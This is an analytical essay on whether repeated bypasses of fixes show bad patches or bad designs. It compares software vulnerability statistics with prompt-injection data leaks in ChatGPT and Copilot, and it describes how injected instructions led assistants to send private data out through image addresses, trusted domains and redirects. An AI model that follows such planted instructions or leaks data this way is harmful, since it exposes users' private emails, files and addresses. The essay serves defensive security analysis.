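The strongest objection to the analogy is that it is easier to tell when XSS has been stopped. An attacker's script either runs or doesn't, and Trusted Types can block many of the routes by which text becomes code. Data, however, can leak through which of two harmless requests is sent. Google's success against XSS is therefore good evidence for removing a capability, such as automatic image loading, but weaker evidence that better checks can make it safe to keep.

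Web security is a weaker guide to classifying language. The failure of XSS filters gives reason to distrust filters for malicious prompts, which have an even larger range of attacks to recognize, but we can't use it to predict how well future models will resist those attacks. The weakest Gemini version that Kurakin and colleagues tested resisted attacks in 1% of scenarios and the strongest in 66%, a larger improvement than browser filters ever made.

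## How can the record separate a bad patch from a bad design?

The clearest sign of a bad design is that researchers bypass successive fixes by exploiting the same false assumption. After a bad patch, bypasses usually have unrelated causes and should become rarer as the vendor corrects its mistakes. The histories of ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot contain both kinds of failure. The time between a fix and the next bypass is easier to determine than the bypass's cause, but it is much weaker evidence.

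### Does patching use up the flaws?

Falling numbers of reports would be a sign of a sound design. If a product's rule is sound, its code contains a limited number of mistakes, and each good patch leaves fewer to find, whereas a rule that no one can complete may never run out of bypasses. However, two studies of ordinary software disagreed about whether reports fall over time.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper for a workshop in May 2004, doubted that patching was making software noticeably safer. One model he used predicts how many flaws people will report each month if the stock is running down:

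r(t) = N × b × e^(−bt)

N is the number of flaws in the program at release, b is the rate at which people find each one, and t is the time since release. As people find flaws, fewer remain, so the report rate r(t) falls. If reports keep arriving at a constant rate, patching hasn't visibly reduced the number of flaws left.

Rescorla fitted trend lines to flaw reports for four programs in ICAT, a US government index of published flaws. The programs included Windows NT 4.0, with 111 flaws, and Solaris 2.5.1, with 106. None of the four showed a significant decline. He then grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for 1999. Combining all the data did produce a downward curve, but partly because the data covered only a few years, so a program released in 2000 couldn't have a five-year-old flaw in 2002.

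He concluded that he couldn't rule out a constant rate, which is weaker than showing that the rate was constant. He also warned that the data were poor. His only measure of how hard people looked for flaws was the number they found, which was also what he was trying to explain.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter responded with more precise data on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. From OpenBSD's security page and four public databases, they collected 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years. They then searched the code's history to find when each flaw had entered it. The first version they studied, from May 1998, already contained 87 of the flaws. These older flaws make a good test because new code couldn't add to their number.

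Reports of the older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, one of which fitted the data acceptably. They used it to estimate that people had found 67.6% of the older flaws by the end of the study, and that the expected rate of reports had fallen from about one every 20 days to one every 42.

The decline was slow. Half of the older flaws that people reported went undiscovered for at least 2.6 years, and the downward trend became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had estimated a faster decline from a smaller data set.

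A later study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the work to 2020, examining 263 flaws in OpenBSD and 1,630 in the Firefox browser. Both programs became less vulnerable with age, but today's developers didn't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

Patching can therefore use up a stock of flaws, but detecting this took years of data and dozens of reports about unchanged code. ChatGPT's record is less than four years old and contains about ten cases, and the product has changed constantly. Nobody could reliably fit a curve like OpenBSD's to it, so most of the evidence has to come from the causes of the bypasses.

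### Flaws that return after a patch

Project Zero, a security research team at Google, looked at how often attackers exploit flaws closely related to ones that were already public. It counted only zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before a patch is available.

| Period | Exploited zero-days | Variants of earlier flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 2022, to 15 June | 18 | At least 9 | At least 50% |
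| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% |

The last row, from Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023), is the latest count of variants. Google's reviews of 2023 and 2025 give totals but not the share that were variants.

In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Stone (2021) blames many of these variants on incomplete patches. She calls a patch complete if it stops every way of exploiting the flaw (correct) and applies the fix everywhere it's needed (comprehensive). Vendors often block only the exploit method shown in the example they receive.

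Attackers exploited a flaw in how Internet Explorer managed memory, and Microsoft patched it in 2018. In September 2019 the same attackers were exploiting a similar flaw. Microsoft's first patch for it failed, so the company issued another in November, which also fixed a variant. By January 2020 the attackers had a fourth version, and they had used the same method of attack every time.

A high share of variants doesn't prove that a design is bad. Stone (2022) describes several causes among that year's cases. In one Windows flaw and one Chromium flaw, the patch had blocked the demonstrated route but left the underlying problem. In two other cases, later software changes had undone old patches. An iPhone patch checked that a number wasn't too large but not that it wasn't too small. Stone thought more thorough patching and testing could have prevented at least half of the zero-days in the first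 half of 2022, which suggests that most of these designs were repairable.

Chrome's record shows what a structural fix can look like. About half of Chrome's known exploitable bugs had been use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. In 2022 Google announced MiraclePtr, a protection against exploiting this whole class of flaw. *We're All in this Together* (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024) reports that attackers exploited eight zero-days in Chrome in 2023, only one fewer than the year before. But for the first time since Google began seeing Chrome zero-days, none was a use-after-free flaw.

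Chrome's zero-day count barely improved, but sorting the cases by cause shows that one kind had disappeared. Eight cases are too few to be sure that MiraclePtr was the reason.

### Five signs to look for

The same approach works for AI products if the public reports explain how each bypass worked. The table lists five signs and what to expect for each if the patch is bad or if the design is bad.

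| Sign | Sound rule with coding errors | Rule that no one can complete |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of successive bypasses | Unrelated mistakes | The same false assumption |
| Scope of each fix | Makes the code follow the rule everywhere | Blocks one route and leaves others to the same harm |
| Time from fix to next bypass | Gets longer as mistakes run out | Doesn't consistently get longer |
| Skill needed and data leaked | More skill, or less data | About the same as before |
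| New features | The existing check covers them | Each one reopens the leak until it gets its own rule |

The cause of a bypass is the most important sign of whether the patch or the design is bad, and a single bypass is sometimes enough to tell. ZombieAgent, for example, would have got past even a flawless check that considered each address separately. Ten bypasses that exploit ten unrelated typing mistakes would be little evidence against the rule.

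Whether a bypass counts as a coding error can depend on the rule's wording. If the rule is "don't leak private data", every leak is a coding error. A fair test needs a rule specific enough for a programmer to implement, such as "remove every link to an outside site". Under that rule, failing to remove EchoLeak's unusual kind of link counts as a coding error.

The preview leak in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is a borderline case. It was a coding error if the rule was that a preview must not contact outside servers without consent, because OpenAI's code failed to enforce that. But if the rule was to intercept certain ways of opening a window, the rule itself was too narrow. The leak is listed below as a coding error because the first rule is closer to what OpenAI promised users.

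The scope of a fix is easy to judge when the vendor explains it. A rule applied only in the web version of a product doesn't cover all of the harm, because the apps can leak the same data. When the vendor keeps its criteria secret, outsiders have to infer the scope from later bypasses, so the first two signs are no longer independent.

The fourth sign is how much a fix achieves. A rule that no one can complete may still be worth having if each version makes attacks harder or reduces what they can steal. For example, a leak that sends one letter at a time is less useful to an attacker than one that sends a whole email.

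Flaws in new features need careful interpretation because well-designed software has them too. In OpenBSD, the code added or changed in version 2.4 had 33 reported flaws per million lines, compared with 8.6 for the original version. Ozment and Schechter noted that the new code included security software, which may have attracted extra scrutiny. For an AI product, reviewers can check whether a central safeguard already covered the new feature or its developers had to add another one.

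### Classifying the ChatGPT and Copilot leaks

The next table applies the first sign to the leaks that followed a fix or got past an existing safeguard. It leaves out the original image leaks in ChatGPT and Bing Chat because there was no earlier fix. Some attacks exploited more than one weakness.

| Event | Code didn't follow the rule | Rule was too narrow | Rule didn't cover that place |
|---|---|---|---|
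| ChatGPT letter-by-letter test, 2023 | | Considered addresses separately | |
| ChatGPT's iPhone and Mac apps | | | Apps lacked the check |
| Imperva's bypass | Accepted part of an approved address | Considered addresses separately | |
| Rehberger's trusted storage | | Trusted a domain that rents out space | |
| Tenable's Bing links | | Trusted a domain that redirects, and considered addresses separately | |
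| ShadowLeak | | | Agent opened the address itself |
| ZombieAgent | | Considered addresses separately | |
| Lockdown Mode preview | Missed a way to open a window | | |
| EchoLeak | Missed a form of link | Trusted Teams to keep the data | |
| SearchLeak | Sanitizer ran too late | Trusted Bing to keep the data | |
| ReLeak, images | | Trusted Bing to keep the data | |
| ReLeak, files | | | Another service processed the file |
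| ReLeak, code | Sandbox let traffic out | | |

Rules that were too narrow played a part in eight of the 13 events, and two assumptions account for all eight. The assumption that an address is safe if nothing in it looks suspicious by itself failed in four events. The assumption that data sent to a trusted domain won't reach anyone else failed in five. Tenable's attack exploited both, so it is included in both counts.

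The five coding errors have much less in common. One involved comparing text, another the order in which two things happened, and a third the network settings of a sandbox. OpenAI or Microsoft could correct each of these without changing what the rule was meant to do. One would expect this pattern from ordinary bad patches.

EchoLeak and SearchLeak each need two labels, because correcting the coding error would have left Microsoft's trust in Teams and Bing in place.

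The other signs suggest different conclusions for the two vendors. ChatGPT's leaks became harder to exploit after OpenAI introduced its stronger address check in 2025. But by then ChatGPT could read a user's email and remember earlier chats, so a smaller leak could reveal more sensitive information.

Copilot's record shows no similar progress. SearchLeak required the user to click a link, but EchoLeak before it and ReLeak after it did not. All three attacks also exploited Microsoft's trust in its own services. This is fairly strong evidence of a design problem in Copilot, although poor implementation made it worse.

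New features reopened the leak in both ChatGPT and Copilot. OpenAI introduced Deep Research in February 2025, and four months later Radware reported ShadowLeak, which leaked data through that feature. In ReLeak, Copilot's ability to save files and run code reopened the leak.

### What the dates can show

Each leak can have three dates: when researchers reported it, when the vendor fixed it, and when the public learned about it. Researchers often wait for the fix before they publish. Babo reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025, OpenAI fixed it 81 days later, and Radware published its account 23 days after that. The publication date therefore depends as much on how long OpenAI took to fix the flaw as on how long Babo took to find it.

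The difference matters when calculating how long a fix lasted:

| Starting point | Next leak | Time until report | Time until publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak fix, early August 2025 | ZombieAgent | About 7 weeks | About 5 months |
| ZombieAgent fix, 16 December 2025 | Lockdown Mode preview | At most 276 days | About 11 months |
| EchoLeak fix, May 2025 | SearchLeak | Unknown | About 13 months |
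| SearchLeak notice, 4 June 2026 | ReLeak, images | 55 to 77 days | 182 days |

The accounts of the preview leak don't give a report date, but the report must have come before OpenAI's fix on 18 September 2026, which sets the upper limit. ReLeak has a range because Cato reported its three flaws between 29 July and 20 August.

Copilot's next leak came six months after SearchLeak by publication date, but less than three months after it by report date. Using publication dates would also make slow vendors look better, because the longer a vendor takes to fix a new flaw, the longer its previous fix appears to have lasted.

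The report dates don't show whether bypasses are becoming rarer. Rehberger partly got around the first url_safe check on the day it appeared, then reported the trusted-storage bypass about ten months later. ZombieAgent came about seven weeks after the ShadowLeak fix. Three intervals of such different lengths are too few to establish a trend, especially since OpenBSD's decline took six years to become statistically significant.

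Some of these intervals don't measure how long a fix lasted. The preview leak used a different feature from ZombieAgent, so it doesn't show whether the ZombieAgent fix held. ReLeak's image attack is closer to a repeat of SearchLeak because both went through Bing. But if Microsoft responded to SearchLeak only by correcting the sanitizer's timing, the route through Bing had never been closed.

### Missing cases and uneven attention

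None of these records has all the data needed to calculate how often fixes fail. When Google first published its figure for 2022, 17 of the 41 exploited zero-days it knew about were variants, or 41%. It later combined its data with those of Mandiant, a security company it had acquired, which raised the 2022 total to 62. The share of variants could therefore be anywhere from 27%, if none of the additional 21 were variants, to 61%, if all of them were.

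Neither percentage measures how often patches fail, because that would require the total number of patches vendors issued, including those nobody got around. That total is also missing for AI products. According to Embrace The Red, researchers have found dozens of similar leaks across AI products since 2023. ChatGPT and Copilot have unusually well-documented histories, and fixes that hold rarely make the news. The 13 events therefore don't show how likely the next fix is to fail.

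Researchers also tend to look where someone has just found a flaw. Zero Day Initiative's *ZDI Threat Hunting 2024* describes finding a flaw in Microsoft Edge by analysing patches and studying how other Windows products handled similar problems. In the AI cases, Babo worked on both ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, and the team behind EchoLeak later found ReLeak. A short interval between findings may partly reflect researchers continuing their earlier work.

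A fall in the number of fixes can be misleading for the same reason. Neuhaus and Plattner found in *Software Security Economics* (2012) that the number of people contributing security fixes to Mozilla and the Tomcat web server changed in proportion to the number of fixes. A drop in fixes might mean that fewer flaws remain or that fewer people are fixing them.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, can also change the number of reports. OpenAI had no such programme when Rehberger first reported the image leak. If reports increase after a company starts paying for them, the product hasn't necessarily become less safe. Researchers also have less reason to report the kinds of flaw that a programme excludes. Google similarly says that the count of zero-days can rise because defenders are detecting more attacks or because vendors are patching badly.

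Attention and rewards mostly affect when people find a flaw and whether they report it, but they can't make an attack work against a rule that would have stopped it. A shared cause among bypasses is therefore better evidence of a bad design than a short interval between them.

The shared causes also remain when the two most doubtful cases are excluded. Imperva's paper has no date, and it's unclear whether OpenAI has closed Tenable's Bing route. Without these cases, considering addresses separately still failed twice in ChatGPT, almost two years apart, and trusting a domain to keep data private failed four times across two vendors.

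### Secret fixes

Vendors don't announce every fix. OpenBSD's developers audited their code extensively for security flaws before version 2.2 and fixed many without reporting them. Ozment and Schechter started their study with version 2.3 because it was the first stable release for which the developers consistently documented flaws.

The practice continues. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in a SonicWall remote-access device that the company patched in March 2024 without announcing the flaw or listing it in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Google found the flaw in late 2025 in an attack tool that combined it with others.

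Secret fixes are especially easy for AI vendors because they run their products on their own servers. A flaw that the vendor finds and fixes itself may never appear in the public record, which would make a rule look sounder than it is. A secret fix can also hide the start of an interval, so that a later bypass looks like an unrelated new leak. Rehberger dates OpenAI's stronger check to "around August 2025", so any interval that starts there is approximate.

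### How severe was SearchLeak?

Severity scores are hard to use for judging whether leaks are getting worse, because different organizations can rate the same leak differently. Microsoft rated SearchLeak 6.5 out of 10, or medium, while Varonis called it "critical". The US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, and Expert Insights explains that the database assessed the attack as needing no action from the user.

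Microsoft's score fits the attack better on this point, since Varonis itself describes the user clicking a link. But a score that accounts for the click can still understate the harm to someone who clicks. The link led to a genuine Microsoft page, so even a careful user might have trusted it.

How much severity appears to rise from SearchLeak to ReLeak depends on the rating used. Microsoft scored ReLeak's code flaw at 8.6, which is 2.1 points above its own score for SearchLeak and 1.1 above the database's score for SearchLeak. Microsoft's severity label was "Critical" for both. It is more informative to compare what the attacks required, such as the click that SearchLeak needed and ReLeak didn't.

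## When should a team stop extending a denylist?

A team should stop extending a denylist when it can't list everything harmful but can describe what it wants to allow, especially if one leak would do serious harm and attackers can practise beforehand. Another bypass that exploits the same false assumption as the last one is also a reason to stop. A denylist can still be useful temporarily, provided the team has scheduled its replacement.

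### The case for a quick denylist

People who run websites often have to protect software they can't easily change, for example because another company wrote it or their own developers are busy. OWASP's *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet*, from a non-profit that publishes security advice for developers, describes a common solution called a virtual patch. This is a rule, usually in a firewall, that intercepts attacks on a known flaw before they reach the application. The application's code doesn't change, so the rule needs less testing than an ordinary patch and can go live sooner.

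A virtual patch can use an allowlist or a denylist. In OWASP's example, part of a web address should contain only a number, but a published attack puts a database command there. An allowlist patch accepts only digits, while a denylist patch rejects a punctuation mark used in the attack. OWASP considers denylist rules faster to write but easier to evade. It finds allowlists hard to maintain across a large site that keeps changing, but practical for a single known weak spot.

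Denylists also tend to break little, because they block only what someone has already identified as an attack. A team can have a new rule log matches without blocking them, to check that it doesn't catch ordinary visitors.

Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025) shows that a denylist can block many attacks in an emergency. React2Shell was a flaw in websites built with Next.js, Vercel's web framework. In the weeks after the flaw became public, Vercel's firewall blocked more than 6 million attempts to exploit it. Vercel also offered researchers $50,000 for each new technique that got past the firewall, and launched the programme within hours of deciding on it. It paid out over $1 million and updated the firewall 20 times in 48 hours.

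The 20 updates also show how incomplete the rules were, even with experts working on a single flaw. Vercel called the rules only the first line of defence because the websites still needed a corrected version of Next.js.

A rule sometimes covers flaws it wasn't written for. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that when the makers of React and Next.js announced new flaws in 2026, firewall rules written for earlier flaws already covered some of them. Cloudflare still urged its customers to update immediately.

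### How long a quick rule stays worthwhile

OWASP argues that halving the risk in ten minutes is better than removing it in 48 hours. This is true at first, but not if the team never follows up. Suppose attacks arrive at a steady rate and the quick rule stops half of them. After T hours, a site with only the quick rule has been exposed for the equivalent of

1/6 + ½ × (T − 1/6) hours

of having no protection, since ten minutes is a sixth of an hour. A site that waits for the full fix is exposed for 48 hours and then not at all. The two are equal when T is just under 96, so after about four days the quick rule alone has let through as many attacks as waiting would have. A team that does both is exposed for the equivalent of about 24 hours.

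The calculation probably overstates the quick rule's benefit, because blocked attackers will look for another way in and the rule is likely to stop fewer attacks over time.

AI vendors also have less need for a quick rule than someone running another company's software, because they can often turn off the risky feature quickly themselves, as Superhuman did.

### What official guidance recommends

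OWASP generally advises using an allowlist at minimum. OWASP's *C5* (2018) warns that a denylist is error-prone and can be dangerous as the only protection, but accepts using one to detect obvious attacks. *C5* also warns against relying mainly on any input check to prevent XSS, because a valid web address can still contain an attack. Replacing a denylist with an allowlist may therefore not be enough.

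OWASP is stricter about software that fetches web addresses supplied by users. Its *A10:2021* (2021) tells developers not to use a denylist for this, because attackers have the tools and skills to get past one. It recommends listing the permitted destinations and turning off redirects. The advice is mainly meant to keep attackers from reaching a company's internal servers, but it also suits AI agents that open web pages. Refusing redirects would have stopped Tenable's leak through Bing, but not the leak through Google Forms.

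*Malicious Cyber Actors Use Cross-Site Scripting Vulnerability to Compromise Systems* (September 2024), by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, calls XSS preventable and says that sanitizing input can fail. The agencies consider it unsustainable to rely only on finding and patching such flaws one at a time. They want executives to have their staff review past flaws and plan how to eliminate the whole class.

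The alert assumes that developers already know how to prevent the flaw. They do for XSS but not for prompt injection, so the alert applies better to how an AI product displays output than to its model.

In May 2026 six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). It includes denylists among the hard limits that organizations should place on an AI agent, as one of several layers. It also warns that an incomplete or outdated allowlist can give an agent access it shouldn't have, and recommends that the agent stop and refer uncertain situations to a person.

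The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. Many of the products in this history don't meet that standard because their main purpose is to work with private emails and files. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is slightly more permissive. He says a system may not be a good use for a language model if the risk that remains after careful design is unacceptable.

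### Conditions that favour a redesign

The size of the harmful set matters most. A denylist can work if that set is small and fixed, such as three old versions of a program that a company wants to keep off its network. The set of web servers an outsider could use is open-ended because anyone can register a new domain in minutes, so adding servers to a denylist takes work without bringing the list noticeably closer to complete. NCC Group's *The disadvantages of a blacklist-based approach to input validation* warns of this workload and of the false sense of security the list can give an organization.

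A redesign also needs a description of what the product should allow that software can check exactly. "Photos that the user uploaded to this conversation" meets that standard, but "trustworthy websites" is a poor description, as the leaks through trusted services showed. A team that can't come up with a better one may have to remove the feature or accept the risk.

A team can accept fewer filter failures when a single failure can do more harm. A spam filter that misses one message in a hundred is still useful, because the missed message does little harm. An assistant that can search a company's mail might send out a merger plan or a password the first time a filter fails, and nobody can get the data back.

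Denylists are also weaker when attackers can test them. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the ways of writing an attack, and an attacker privately tries 50 of them at random. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

Improving the filter to 99% only lowers the chance to about 40%. Once one version works, the attacker can send the victim just that one. Real attempts aren't independent, and a skilled attacker will do better than random guessing. But a vendor that watches for failed attempts may be able to intervene before one works.

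A team's own tests can be misleading for the same reason. MITRE notes that common attacks may fail against an incomplete denylist while slight variations succeed. Repeating the reported attack after a patch is therefore very weak evidence that the patch blocks variations of it.

### Conditions that favour a temporary denylist

A temporary denylist makes the most sense when attackers are already using a known method and the proper fix will take days or weeks. It is also reasonable when another company controls the faulty code, or when a successful attack would do limited damage that the team can reverse.

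A denylist rule should block more than the example in the vulnerability report. OWASP warns against rules that match only the exact text of a published attack, because such rules soon lose most of their value. It recommends that whoever found the flaw test the new rule, and that the team reconsider the fix if that person gets around it.

A temporary denylist rule can easily become permanent because replacing it feels less urgent once the reported attack stops working. To prevent this, the team can decide at the start who will build the replacement, when it is due, and what would move that date forward, such as a bypass that would have worked even if the rule had been implemented correctly.

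A team can keep the denylist after switching to its replacement. According to OWASP, many organizations keep old rules because they produce useful records of attempted attacks, which fits MITRE's advice to use denylists for detection. With the replacement in place, an attack that isn't on the list should still fail.

### Warnings that people learn to ignore

OpenAI makes a good objection that people learn to click through warnings when allowlists are strict, especially if the list applies to every link they might want to open. A vendor can instead restrict only what loads automatically. If an answer contains a picture from an unlisted server, the product can replace it with a plain link that the user can open without a warning. Most people reading a summary of their email will never want to open that link, so they lose very little.

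OpenAI's check makes a similar distinction by warning users only about addresses that its crawler hasn't seen on the public web. That should produce fewer warnings than a short list of approved websites would.

Restricting only automatic loading doesn't stop leaks through deliberate clicks or through link previews in other apps. It is also less helpful for agents that have to open pages to do their work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend human approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, and list outgoing network connections as an example. Asking for approval before each of 50 page visits would cause the problem that OpenAI describes. But the agencies also say that people, not the agent, should decide in advance which actions need approval. A company could therefore let an agent open public pages freely until the agent has private data,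 and then require approval.

### An invented example: a support chatbot

Suppose a furniture shop uses a chatbot to help its support staff. Customers send complaints with photos of damaged goods. The chatbot summarizes each complaint for an employee and displays the photos alongside. It can also look up any customer's orders and home address.

A researcher reports that a complaint containing hidden instructions can make the chatbot put another customer's address into the web address of an image. The employee's browser then sends it to the researcher's server. The shop considers three fixes:

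- A longer denylist, which blocks the researcher's server and the way the image was written.
- An allowlist of image servers, which permits the shop's own photo server and those of its delivery companies.
- Photo numbers, where the chatbot can't display an image by writing its address. It writes "photo 2", and ordinary software displays the second photo attached to that complaint. Any web address in the answer appears as a link that loads nothing until someone clicks.

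| Fix | Leaks that remain possible | What breaks | What the shop must maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer denylist | Through any server or form of image not on the list | Almost nothing | The list, after every new report or change to the display |
| Allowlist of image servers | Through a listed server that stores, redirects or forwards requests | Pictures hosted elsewhere | The list, and checks on who owns each server and what it does |
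| Photo numbers | Through a clicked link or another of the chatbot's tools | Pictures not attached to the complaint | The software that finds the photos, and the rules for uploads |

Photo numbers suit this shop best. The shop can't list everything harmful, but it can describe exactly which pictures its staff need. One leak could reveal where a customer lives, and anyone can submit test complaints. The main inconvenience is that customers who now send a link to a photo would have to upload it.

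The shop's photo server still shouldn't show customers when an employee viewed each photo, because the chatbot's choice of photos could itself reveal information. MDN's *Input validation* recommends that a site accept only the types of uploaded files it needs, limit their size and, if possible, store them on a separate server. The shop could also keep an allowlist containing only its photo server, in case a programming error lets the chatbot write image addresses again.

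Another change, limiting the model's access, would reduce the damage from every kind of leak. David C recommends that while a model is processing text from someone, it should have no more access than that person has, an idea from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When reading a complaint, the shop's chatbot could then look up only the orders of the customer who sent it, so a malicious customer could steal only their own data.

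Photo numbers might take a few weeks to build. In the meantime, the shop could remove pictures from the summaries and have staff open the photos separately. If that slowed staff too much, a denylist would be a reasonable stopgap. The choice would also differ for a chatbot that could read only the shop's public catalogue, since a leak would reveal little beyond the complaint itself.

### What to publish with a fix

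Outsiders can judge a fix only if they know its rule. A statement that a vendor has "improved protections against data leaks" doesn't tell them whether it corrected a coding error, added a domain to a denylist or stopped loading images. A useful notice would include:

- the rule, in enough detail to tell whether a given request should succeed
- the apps, features and background services that follow the rule, and those that don't
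- any destinations the rule trusts, and what the vendor checked before trusting them
- known leaks that remain possible
- the dates of the report and the fix, and whether the fix is temporary
- whether the vendor looked for real attacks, and how far back its records go

CISA and the FBI also ask companies to list their flaws in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and to accurately identify the type of weakness and its root cause. If a company labelled a flaw CWE-184, for example, readers would know that an incomplete denylist was involved. The notice would still have to explain whether the code or the rule was at fault.

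OpenAI's account of its address check is a good partial example. It explains the rule, describes the "one specific guarantee" that OpenAI wants to provide, and lists several things the check doesn't guarantee. Rehberger wrote in Embrace The Red that he liked the transparency. But he was also concerned that some of OpenAI's developers might not use the check, so a notice should also list the features the check covers.

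Vendors who worry that publishing a rule will help attackers can leave out the working attack and delay the notice until the fix has reached every user. Secrecy didn't protect url_safe for long, because Imperva worked out part of its rule through testing. Publishing a denylist is riskier than publishing other rules, because the list shows attackers exactly what it misses. The furniture shop could safely publish its rule about photo numbers, because knowing it wouldn't help anyone get an outside image displayed.
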